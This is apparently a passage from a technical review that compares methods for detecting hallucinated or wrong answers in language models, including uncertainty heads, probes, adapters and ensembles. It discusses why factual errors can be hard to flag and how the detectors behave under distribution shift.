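The uncertainty head did best for both models. Its lead of 0.05 over Factoscope on Mistral comes from only 100 biographies, and claims in the same biography aren't independent, so that gap alone would be weak evidence. The larger gap on Gemma makes chance a less likely explanation. Lookback Lens was at a disadvantage because the prompts included no source text. Its result shows that attention carries some information about factual errors, but not how well the method detects the faithfulness errors it was designed for.

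To find out which inputs matter, Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same type of head on different signals and compared the results on separate biographies:

| Input to the head | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Factoscope signals | 0.588 |
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |

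Adding hidden states to the best set of inputs lowered the PR-AUC by 0.053. Adding inputs can't remove information, so the drop must come from training. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while heads with attention weights sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the large amount of topic-specific information in hidden states. The comparison shows that hidden states were a poor input for a head of this size with this much data, not that they contain less information about errors. A linear probe, which has far fewer parameters, might have less trouble with them.

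### Adapters trained as detectors

A probe has to use the hidden states that the model developed for predicting the next token. A low-rank adapter can change these states to make errors easier to detect. Unlike the members of a LoRA ensemble, this kind of adapter is trained on labelled errors.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors on versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The first was a small network on the frozen model's last hidden state. The second added a rank-8 adapter to the model. The third also used an adapter, but trained the model to choose "yes" or "no" when asked whether the proposed answer was correct. The training data consisted of about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets.

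On multiple-choice MMLU, all three methods beat the untrained scores. Without the answer options, the model had to write its own answer, and the frozen model's states were no longer enough. The adapters did clearly better. Around 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors that can flag hallucinations while the model is still writing. The detectors score individual tokens for false names, dates, citations and similar details, so they don't need to wait for a complete claim. A linear probe uses the hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers, and the stronger version adds adapters to all the earlier layers.

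In a false detail such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, although all the tokens get the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

$p_i$ is the score of token $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $w_i$ is a weight that makes tokens inside a labelled detail count ten times as much as others, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The second sum runs over whole details $s$ and uses only the highest token score in each. Training starts with $\omega = 0$ and ends with $\omega = 1$. By the end, a high score on "02" is enough to detect the error, but every token of a correct detail must still score low.

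The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web. At about $0.70 per answer they were more than 20 times as expensive as those of Shelmanov and colleagues, which cost about 3 cents per biography. The table shows AUROCs on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and on TriviaQA, for two Llama models:

| Detector | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
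|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The advantage of training is clearest on long answers. On TriviaQA, entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe for the smaller model. The TriviaQA values are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or in none, which removes many borderline cases.

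Obeso and colleagues also trained an adapter to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a sentence contains a hallucination, much like the third detector of Kapoor and colleagues. On long answers, the adapter did only marginally better than the untrained model asked the same question, which had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68. Putting the task into words, which helped with short answers, may therefore not help with sentences in long ones.

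Their label checks give an idea of how noisy such data are. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 42 of 50 details. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia. The pipeline found 80.6% of them but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged details.

False rejections at this rate would limit the AUROC that even a perfect detector could reach. Suppose 30% of the details are false and the pipeline rejects 15.8% of the true ones at random. About 27% of the details labeled "hallucinated" would then be true, and a detector that separated true from false perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.87. The adapters reached 0.89 and 0.90. More than 30% of the details may have been false, or the labels may have been better than the check suggests. The detectors may also have learned some of the pipeline's mistakes, which is plausible because the pipeline counts a detail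 as hallucinated when it finds too little information to decide. Rare but real names would often be mislabeled for this reason, and a detector can learn to recognize rarity.

### Does the adapter change the answers?

An adapter that changes hidden states also changes the model's next-token probabilities unless something prevents it. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's answer over the original's, so 50% means no difference in quality.

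| Detector | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapter | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, weak language-modelling penalty | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, strong KL penalty | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the adapters made the model noticeably worse. The weak penalty in the third row, which increases when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, didn't help much, yet most of the experiments use it by default. The KL penalty increases with any difference between the original and modified next-token distributions. When it made up half of the total loss, the model's answers were about as good as before and the AUROC fell by only 0.004. Most of the adapters' benefit therefore doesn't depend on changing how the model writes.

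Some lightly penalised adapters also made the model more cautious. When asked about a referee, the original 70B model confidently gave a wrong name. The modified model also gave a wrong name, but added that it couldn't confirm the name. Obeso and colleagues call these cases anecdotal and saw them only when the probe used the last layer.

Kapoor and colleagues avoid the problem by having the original model write the answer and using the version with the adapter only to score it. The adapter therefore can't change the answer, but the system has to switch weights and process the text again. They still penalize the adapted model for moving away from the original, mainly because this improves calibration. The penalty reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

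Even a detector with an AUROC near 0.9 may be too unreliable to control what a model says. On LongFact, the adapters caught about 70% of false details when they wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, stopping the model and making it abstain whenever a token scored above 0.5. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from about 212 to 96.

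### Uncertainty or a prediction of error?

Whether these detectors measure uncertainty depends on the definition of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues describe two definitions, the entropy of the model's predictions and pointwise risk, which is the expected loss of a prediction under the true distribution of answers. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the risk is the probability of being wrong. A model that gives 99% of its probability to 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed has an entropy of around 0.1 bits, but the risk of its answer is 1 because the tower was completed in 1889.

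A detector trained on labelled errors estimates the risk that an output contains an error. One can call this risk uncertainty, but it may be high even when the model assigns high probability to the output, so "error predictor" would be a clearer name than "uncertainty head".

Other learned scores do target the model's uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts such scores by the source of their labels, which can be the model's sampled answers, another model's judgments or the correct answer. Semantic entropy probes, for example, use hidden states to predict how much the meanings of sampled answers would vary. If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, the probe is trained to score that answer zero, while an error detector is trained to score it high.

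Error detectors can also succeed by recognising difficult questions. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing every answer in the training data with an incorrect option while keeping the original labels for whether the model had been right. The detector could then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but nothing from the model's answers. It did about as well as the small network on frozen states but much worse than the same detector trained on the real answers, so recognising hard questions explains only part of the performance. They also found that Mistral could often predict LLaMA-2's errors better than LLaMA-2 could, which would be surprising if the score mainly reflected information available only inside the model being judged.

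Nor is the score automatically a probability. *Gaokerena* describes the head's output as calibrated, but Shelmanov and colleagues adjusted how heavily false claims count in training. If false claims count five times as much as true ones, a claim with a 20% chance of being false gets an ideal score of

$$\frac{5 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 0.56$$

This doesn't affect the ranking of claims, and so leaves PR-AUC unchanged, but a user who took the score literally would overestimate the risk.

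An error detector has an advantage over entropy when a model is confident in a false answer. Two answers with identical output probabilities can have different hidden states and attention weights, so a detector can give them different scores. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) provides some evidence of this advantage. The table compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with a probe on the hidden state of its final token. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

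| Model | TruthfulQA, log-probability | TruthfulQA, probe | TriviaQA, log-probability | TriviaQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.739 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.591 | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

The probe improved AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA but made little difference on TriviaQA, as one would expect if misconceptions produce confident errors that output probabilities miss. However, an untrained score based on the raw values behind Gemma's token probabilities reached 0.790 on TruthfulQA, higher than any of the probes. The AUROCs also pool all errors. A stricter test would include only answers to which the model gave a high probability and check whether the detector can still separate false answers from true ones.

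Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty heads can't solve the problem of models trained to provide misinformation, because such models are confident in their false answers. A false passage in the prompt can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini insert plausible errors into supporting passages. On questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the altered one, a single-model uncertainty score tended to be lower for the wrong answers than for the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues did not report how well their probes detect these errors.

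## Why factual errors are harder to flag, and when they are not

With BatchEnsemble, the best classifiers of Arteaga and colleagues correctly classified 97.8% of outputs in the faithfulness test and 68.0% in the factual test. These accuracies are easier to compare with other results when converted to AUROCs. Suppose a classifier's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With 43% of the answers wrong, as on MMLU, an accuracy of 68% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which is typical for factual questions. An accuracy of 97.8% corresponds to more than 0.99, which is exceptional. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the faithfulness result needs explaining at least as much as the factual one.

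The gap has four plausible explanations. Models may have learned false claims that don't raise their uncertainty, ensemble members may make the same mistakes, the two types of error may involve different types of uncertainty, or one test may have been easier.

### Missing answers and false beliefs

The explanation from false beliefs has three premises:

1. When a passage lacks the answer, the model has several plausible ways to continue, such as a name from the passage or "I don't know". It divides its probability among them, so entropy is high.
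2. When training text has taught the model something false, one continuation dominates, just as it would for a true statement, so entropy is low.
3. Most faithfulness errors come from missing answers, and most factual errors come from false beliefs.

False beliefs can produce very low entropy. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, and it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained but had since become outdated. They report the model's raw scores for five possible first tokens. Counting only those five, "Joe" had a probability of about 98%, and the entropy was 0.14 bits.

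The third premise is the weak one, because many factual errors are guesses made when the model lacks the information. Suppose a model is asked for an obscure painter's birth year and assigns equal probability to 32 years. The entropy is 5 bits, more than twice the 2.02 bits at the start of the unsupported park name. If most factual errors were guesses of this kind, they should be at least as easy to flag as answers to unanswerable questions. The explanation therefore works only if the model assigns high probability to a large share of its factual errors.

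### How often models are confidently wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They adapted a procedure from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), which separates errors due to missing knowledge from errors that occur despite it:

1. The model answers a trivia question once with its most likely tokens and five times with some randomness. The question stays in the dataset only if the answers are consistently correct.
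2. The model gets the same question in a new setting. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob tries to answer questions from his cleverer classmate Alice, and the prompt contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. Simhi and colleagues keep the cases where the model's most likely answer is now wrong.
4. They measure certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, or by semantic entropy. An error counts as certain if it passes a threshold.

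They choose the threshold $T^*$ that misclassifies the fewest answers if one treats every certain answer as correct and every uncertain one as wrong:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\text{errors with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{correct answers with certainty below } t\big)$$

This step uses equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Errors are much rarer in the full data, so keeping the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain.

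In the main results, which cover two versions of Mistral 7B, between 10% and 40% of the errors passed the threshold. Results were similar for Llama and Gemma models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the problem worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Using a larger model didn't help, since Gemma-2-27B made errors with about the same certainty as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more.

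Some errors would pass any threshold by chance, but the same questions tended to cause confident errors in both settings. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

These percentages cover only questions that the model had answered correctly before. Simhi and colleagues excluded the rest, so their data contain neither guesses from ignorance nor false beliefs like the outdated president. Guesses would lower the share of confident errors and false beliefs would raise it, so the share among all factual errors could differ in either direction. Most of the models made more than 1,000 errors on at most 20,000 questions, an error rate of at least 5%. If 10% to 40% of those errors were confident, a change of setting produced a confident error on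 at least 0.5% to 2% of the questions. Confident errors are therefore rare among all answers but common among the errors that the new settings caused.

The threshold also matters. In one of the main results, a first-token probability just above 0.5 passes the threshold, although the entropy can then be 1 bit or more. In the Alice and Bob setting, a model may give a wrong answer because Bob, the weaker student, would give it. The model's certainty would then be about what Bob is likely to say. The child setting avoids this problem, and confident errors occurred there too.

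A model may be uncertain when it gives a wrong answer, even if it can produce the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer when it commits to a wrong one, counting all tokens that express the same answer together. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of errors occurred while the correct answer had substantial probability, and the share rose with model size. If the correct answer has 30% probability and one wrong answer has the other 70%, the entropy over answers is 0.88 bits. An uncertainty score that groups answers by meaning could flag many of these errors.

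### The ceiling that confident errors impose

Confident errors limit even an otherwise perfect uncertainty score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and it is as certain of 90 wrong answers as it is of the 700 correct ones. Assume that the other 210 errors all get higher uncertainty scores than any correct answer. A randomly chosen error then has a 70% chance of being among those 210, where it always beats a correct answer, and a 30% chance of being among the 90, where it beats a correct answer half the time. The AUROC is

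$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

In general, if a share $c$ of the errors is as confident as the correct answers, the AUROC can't exceed $1 - c/2$.

The effect on a user is more serious than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.85. Flagging the 210 uncertain errors leaves 790 answers, of which 90, or 11.4%, are wrong. A stricter threshold can't lower this error rate. To catch 45 of the remaining 90 errors, the detector must also flag about 350 correct answers, which is half of them. That leaves about 395 answers, of which 45, or 11.4%, are still wrong.

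With $c$ between 10% and 40%, the range Simhi and colleagues found for their errors, the ceiling would be between 0.95 and 0.80. This is only an illustration, because an error above their threshold isn't necessarily as certain as a typical correct answer. Many published AUROCs for factual questions are lower, at 0.70 to 0.78, so confident errors are probably not the only obstacle. Models are also often unsure of correct answers. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions the model had answered correctly every time before. A threshold that flags uncertain guesses also flags these answers.

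A detector that uses more than output probabilities can do better than those probabilities alone allow. Simhi and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that a probing-based method detects these confident errors better than existing methods. This fits the earlier evidence that probes on hidden states can detect common misconceptions that output probabilities miss.

### Members that share their mistakes

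Members of a LoRA ensemble or BatchEnsemble can inherit the same factual error from their shared pretrained weights, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples may not correct it. An ensemble may therefore add little to a single model on factual questions.

Shared pretraining doesn't explain why factual errors are harder to flag than faithfulness errors. The ability to read a passage also comes mostly from pretraining, so ensemble members should share misreadings too. Repeated sampling from one fine-tuned model, which has no other members to share mistakes with, still left a gap of 22.5 points between Arteaga and colleagues' two tests.

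Separately pretrained models would help flag a false claim that only one of them has learned, but not a myth that is common in all their training data.

### Which type of uncertainty?

Arteaga and colleagues conjecture, but could not confirm, that faithfulness errors reflect aleatoric uncertainty and factual errors reflect epistemic uncertainty. If so, this could explain why factual errors are harder to flag. When the context lacks the answer, every ensemble member's predictions would have high entropy, which can be measured with a single model. When the model lacks the knowledge, the uncertainty would appear only as disagreement between members, and members built on one frozen model disagree too little for a reliable measurement.

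The first step is doubtful. If the instructions require "I don't know" when the passage lacks the answer, that is the only correct response to an unanswerable question. More training can teach a model to give this response, as it did for Arteaga and colleagues' models. Errors that more data can remove are a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The second step is also doubtful, because the ensemble members can all lack the same knowledge, such as the square root of 123456789. The formula then classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric.

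Manchingal and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from the same adapters they used to detect wrong answers. They replaced the passages for 250 questions, so that the text no longer supported the answer, and compared the uncertainty scores with those for 250 intact prompts. The AUROC here is the chance that a prompt with a replaced passage gets a higher score than an intact one:

| Score on Gemma-2-9B | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage |
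|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.739 | 0.568 |
| Base model, semantic entropy | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.830 | 0.683 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Five adapters, credal bound | 0.873 | 0.882 |

The results are the opposite of what Arteaga and colleagues expected. For missing answers, mutual information did slightly better than predictive entropy on both datasets. It should be a poor signal there if missing answers mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures only disagreement. For wrong answers to TriviaQA questions without a passage, where the conjecture predicts that disagreement should matter most, mutual information did worse, at 0.706 against 0.777.

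These results don't support matching each type of error with its own type of uncertainty, but they don't decisively refute the idea either. Mutual information leads by only 0.024 and 0.040 in the table, and the adapters learned from genuine passages, so they may disagree about a replaced passage just because it is unfamiliar. The test also labels prompts, not answers, and doesn't record whether the model made a faithfulness error.

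### Two tests of unequal difficulty

Factual errors may also have been harder to flag because the tests differ in ways that have little to do with faithfulness or truth. One-letter answers on MMLU gave the classifiers fewer distinct features, while in the faithfulness test the classifiers only had to recognise "I don't know".

The second difference is probably much more important than the first. One-letter answers do not prevent good detection, since entropy over a few letters isn't affected by wording. On the four-option science questions of ARC-Challenge, which come without a passage, the predictive entropy of Manchingal and colleagues' five adapters had an AUROC of 0.834. Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a single token may even make the task easier for repeated sampling. The second difference could account for most of the gap, because recognising a stock phrase is a very different problem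 from recognising a wrong answer among answers of the same form.

This explanation fits the two headline accuracies best, but even if the two tests were unequal, factual errors might still be harder to flag in a fairer comparison. Checking this requires results where the labels mean the same thing with and without a passage.

### Results with and without a passage

Several studies have used the same detector on both kinds of question and counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the reference. For the Gemma rows below, Manchingal and colleagues asked TriviaQA questions with and without a passage. The Llama and Qwen values, from Hu and colleagues, are for models before fine-tuning. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers on several uncertainty scores of one model. Their datasets included SimpleQA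 and DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. All values are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Model and score | With a passage | Without a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, entropy | TriviaQA 0.850 | TriviaQA 0.729 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five adapters, predictive entropy | TriviaQA 0.847 | TriviaQA 0.777 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five adapters, credal bound | TriviaQA 0.850 | TriviaQA 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy | SQuAD 0.716 | TriviaQA 0.821, NQ-Open 0.703 |
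| Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy | SQuAD 0.667 | TriviaQA 0.832, NQ-Open 0.767 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, score combination | DROP 0.74 | |
| GPT-4o, score combination | DROP 0.74 | |
| GPT-4o-mini, score combination | | SimpleQA 0.78 |

The Gemma results are the only ones in the table that use the same dataset with and without a passage, and they support the claim that errors are harder to flag without one. However, the difference of 0.121 for the base model is hard to interpret. On the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, base Gemma was right 71.0% of the time with a passage and 73.5% without one. A passage that contains the answer should improve accuracy, as it did for a version of Gemma with one adapter and a Laplace posterior, which reached 90.0% with the passage and 75.5% without. Base Gemma may therefore have made errors of a different kind when it had a passage, such as answers in an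 unexpected form, and these could be easy to flag.

The five adapters did not have this problem. Their predictive entropy did better with the passage by 0.070, but with 250 questions per setting, this is less than two standard errors. For the credal bound, which compares the meanings of complete answers, the difference was only 0.017. The apparent difficulty of flagging factual errors therefore depends partly on the score used.

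The adapters also allow a rough test of whether shared beliefs hold ensembles back on factual questions. If so, five adapters should improve on the base model less without a passage than with one. The reverse happened for entropy. The ensemble was no better than the base model with a passage and 0.048 better without one, though fine-tuning alone may explain this improvement.

The results of Hu and colleagues go against the general claim that factual errors are harder to flag. For both models in the table, semantic entropy detected errors on TriviaQA much better than errors on SQuAD. Fine-tuning with LoRA narrowed the gap, but Llama still reached only 0.803 on SQuAD, compared with 0.874 on TriviaQA. The results of Chauhan and colleagues point in the same direction but are weaker evidence, because the DROP and SimpleQA values belong to different models and differ by only 0.04.

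Differences in difficulty could easily produce gaps of this size. For Llama, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.118 higher on TriviaQA than on NQ-Open, although neither dataset supplies a passage, and this difference is about as large as the effect of the passage for base Gemma. Questions that almost every model answers correctly, or that have several acceptable answers, can change the AUROC with or without a passage.

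Grading mistakes may also explain part of the low AUROC on SQuAD, where the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. These mistakes matter more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader also rejects 2% of the 920 correct ones. About 18 of the 98 answers labelled wrong are then correct, and even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only about 0.91. With 400 wrong answers, the same grader would mislabel 12 correct ones, and a perfect detector would reach about 0.99. Grading mistakes probably don't explain all of the low AUROC, since the observed values of 0.716 and 0.667 are far below 0.91.

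These comparisons do not support a general rule that factual errors are harder to flag. They do suggest that one faithfulness error, answering an unanswerable question, may be easier to flag than another, misreading a passage. The test by Arteaga and colleagues contained only questions without an answer in the passage. Every SQuAD question has its answer in the passage, so the errors there are mostly misreadings, and before fine-tuning the average token entropy detected them with AUROCs of just 0.638 for Llama and 0.656 for Qwen.

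### When the model remembers an answer

Even unanswerable questions are not always easy to flag. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages, base Gemma's entropy separated replaced from intact prompts moderately well on CoQA (AUROC 0.739) but hardly at all on TriviaQA (0.568). A likely reason is that CoQA questions are about events in the passage, such as what a character did next, whereas TriviaQA questions are about the world. Even with the wrong article, a model may still be able to answer from its training which country won a war.

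A model that answers from memory can produce a faithfulness hallucination with very low entropy, such as "Paris" when the passage doesn't answer the question. So unanswerable questions are probably easiest to flag when the model has no answer in memory and has learned to abstain. Both conditions seem likely in the SQuAD test, where many questions ask about small details and the models had trained on "I don't know" answers. The credal bound still reached 0.882 on TriviaQA, so the adapters' probabilities changed when the passage was wrong, even though one model's first-token entropy barely showed it.

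### When the passage itself is wrong

Misleading passages show most clearly why a single uncertainty score can't serve both purposes. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question in three conditions: without a passage, with the correct passage, and with one containing plausible errors. They called a model mostly correct on a question if more than 60% of its answers were right and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

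Their epistemic uncertainty score doesn't require an ensemble. It uses the raw scores $a_k$ that the model gives to the $K$ highest-scoring tokens before converting them to probabilities:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Higher raw scores therefore mean lower uncertainty. In the example about the president, the five printed scores give an uncertainty of 0.045 without a passage. After Zhou and colleagues added a passage falsely stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the highest score rose from 30.6 to 45.3 and the uncertainty fell to 0.033. One wrong answer replaced another, and the probability of the first token rose from about 98% to more than 99.99%.

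The same happened on a larger scale. Uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly correct ones, as hoped, but it also tended to fall when a false passage turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones. This second drop was largest for Gemma.

The comparison is limited because Zhou and colleagues averaged only the lowest token uncertainty scores in each answer, which describe its most confident part. Copying a long name from a passage could lower this average even if the model was uncertain which name to choose. They also show distributions without reporting how well the score separates right from wrong answers when passages are false. Still, the direction of the change counts against using low uncertainty as evidence of truth.

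In systems that retrieve documents, low uncertainty may mean that an answer follows the retrieved text, that the model has memorized the answer, or both. Memorization probably explains the earlier result of Fadeeva and colleagues. When they removed the retrieved passages, their model tended to assign a higher probability to unsupported claims than to supported ones, so by this measure faithfulness errors came with less uncertainty.

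A model given a false passage can answer faithfully and confidently and still be wrong. The model's memory can reveal the error if that memory is correct, as it was for the questions that Zhou and colleagues' models answered correctly before they saw the false text. If the memory contains the same mistake, catching the error requires another source, such as a second document.

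## How the detectors behave under distribution shift

Most of the results so far come from tests on the same type of data that the detectors, or the models they monitor, were trained on. In ordinary use, the questions, the documents and eventually the model change. Arteaga and colleagues tested one such change and got accuracies between 61.9% and 63.3% for all four of their methods. They concluded that uncertainty-based detection is still limited outside the training distribution. But Chauhan and colleagues moved detectors from one dataset to another and lost almost no performance. The two results are compatible because "distribution shift" covers several different changes.

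### Which part is on unfamiliar ground?

Two parts of such a system can learn from data. The language model, including any adapters, produces the probabilities and internal signals. The detector uses them to flag hallucinations, and may be a trained classifier, an uncertainty head or just a threshold. New data can differ from what one part was trained on but resemble what the other was trained on.

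| Change | Example | New to the language model? | New to the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset for the same task | Maths problems from a different collection | Only to its adapters, if it has any | Yes |
| Another topic or language | Questions about cities instead of people | Usually not | Yes |
| Replaced evidence | A passage about something else | Yes, if its adapters trained on matching passages | Yes, if it learned from matching passages |
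| Another type of question | Unanswerable questions after training on answerable ones | Yes | Only if nobody retrains it |
| Another model | A new version from the same developer | The model itself is new | Yes |

A detector can also fail in two ways. Let $s$ be the signals for an answer. The odds that the answer is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}{P(\text{right}\mid s)} = \frac{p(s\mid\text{wrong})}{p(s\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

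The last fraction depends only on how often the model makes mistakes. If only that rate changes, the odds for every answer go up or down by the same factor. The ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same, but a fixed threshold now flags the wrong share of answers. If the signals also start to look different for right or wrong answers, the ranking can get worse too, and this is the only one of the two problems that AUROC can reveal.

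### Another dataset for the same task

Chauhan and colleagues tested score combinations on two Google models (Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). For short answers, each combination used fewer than 20 scores, based on token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers and the model's own judgement of its answer. They trained four types of classifier on these scores, including logistic regression and a random forest.

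To test transfer, they trained each classifier on one dataset and applied it to a related one. The pairs were two collections of maths problems, two sets of factual questions (HotpotQA and SimpleQA), and two sets of paragraphs, one about rivers and one about edible mushrooms. They tested these three pairs in both directions, and a fourth pair, of programming tasks, in one direction because one of its datasets was small. This gave seven transfers for each of the four models, or 28 in total, and they averaged each result over 25 random splits of the data.

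In 13 of the 28 cases the transferred combination did as well as one trained on the target dataset, and it was never more than 0.03 AUROC worse. It beat the best single score in 23 cases, tied in two and did worse in three, by 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the confidence intervals.

Chauhan and colleagues made the comparison with single scores strict by picking the best single score using the test labels. But they also picked the best type of classifier separately for the transferred and ordinary combinations. Someone without labelled answers from the new dataset couldn't make that choice, so the real loss may be somewhat larger than 0.03.

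Some of the shifts were also mild. The prompts about rivers and mushrooms used the same sentence and differed only in the name. The factual pair is a harder test, because GPT-4o got 7% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and 73% of the SimpleQA questions. AUROC hides the practical effect of this difference. Between the two datasets, the odds of an error rise by a factor of

$$\frac{0.73/0.27}{0.07/0.93} \approx 36$$

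Suppose a classifier trained on HotpotQA gives a SimpleQA answer a 10% chance of being wrong. If the signals are distributed the same way in both datasets among wrong answers, and likewise among correct ones, the correct probability would be about 80%. A 50% threshold would fail to flag the answer because the classifier's estimate is only 10%.

Chauhan and colleagues found that their best combinations were well calibrated on the dataset they had trained on, with an average gap of at most 0.06 between confidence and accuracy. They suggest that thresholds therefore need little tuning for each dataset. However, they report only AUROCs for transfer, and the calculation above suggests that the detectors would often be poorly calibrated on a new dataset. A small labelled sample could correct much of this. Grading 100 answers would be enough to estimate an error rate of 73% to within about 9 percentage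 points, and one could then multiply the predicted odds by the factor that corrects for the new rate. This works only if nothing but the error rate has changed.

The LoRA ensemble in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* provides a similar test for the model's side of the system. Manchingal and colleagues trained five adapters on OpenBookQA and used them without further training on ARC-Challenge. Both datasets contain science questions with four options. The scores have no trained classifier, so only the adapters were on new ground. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers with Gemma-2-9B were:

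| Score | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.866 | 0.762 | 0.104 |
| One adapter, Kronecker-factored posterior | 0.931 | 0.819 | 0.112 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.110 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.941 | 0.815 | 0.126 |
| Five adapters, credal bound | 0.942 | 0.830 | 0.112 |

Every score got worse by about 0.1. Most of the decline probably comes from the questions rather than from transferring the adapters, because the base model has no adapters and dropped almost as much. The ensemble's entropy was ahead of the base model's by 0.078 on OpenBookQA and by 0.072 on ARC-Challenge, so its advantage barely shrank.

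The ensemble's confidence values transferred less well. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points for the ensemble, and from 6.7 to 9.5 for the base model. The ensemble was still better calibrated, but its lead shrank from 5.0 to 2.7 points.

Llama-3.1-8B is an exception to the good ranking results. On the 80% of ARC-Challenge questions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 85.8% for the base model but only 81.0% for the ensemble when ranked by predictive entropy. Ranking the same ensemble's answers by the credal bound gave 89.0%, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from how the two scores rank the questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, all three accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

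### New topics, new languages and probes

Shelmanov and colleagues trained their uncertainty head on biographies and then tested it on seven other topics. Its PR-AUC on those topics ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, compared with 0.66 on Mistral's biographies. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the detector ranks claims less well, because PR-AUC also falls when errors become rarer.

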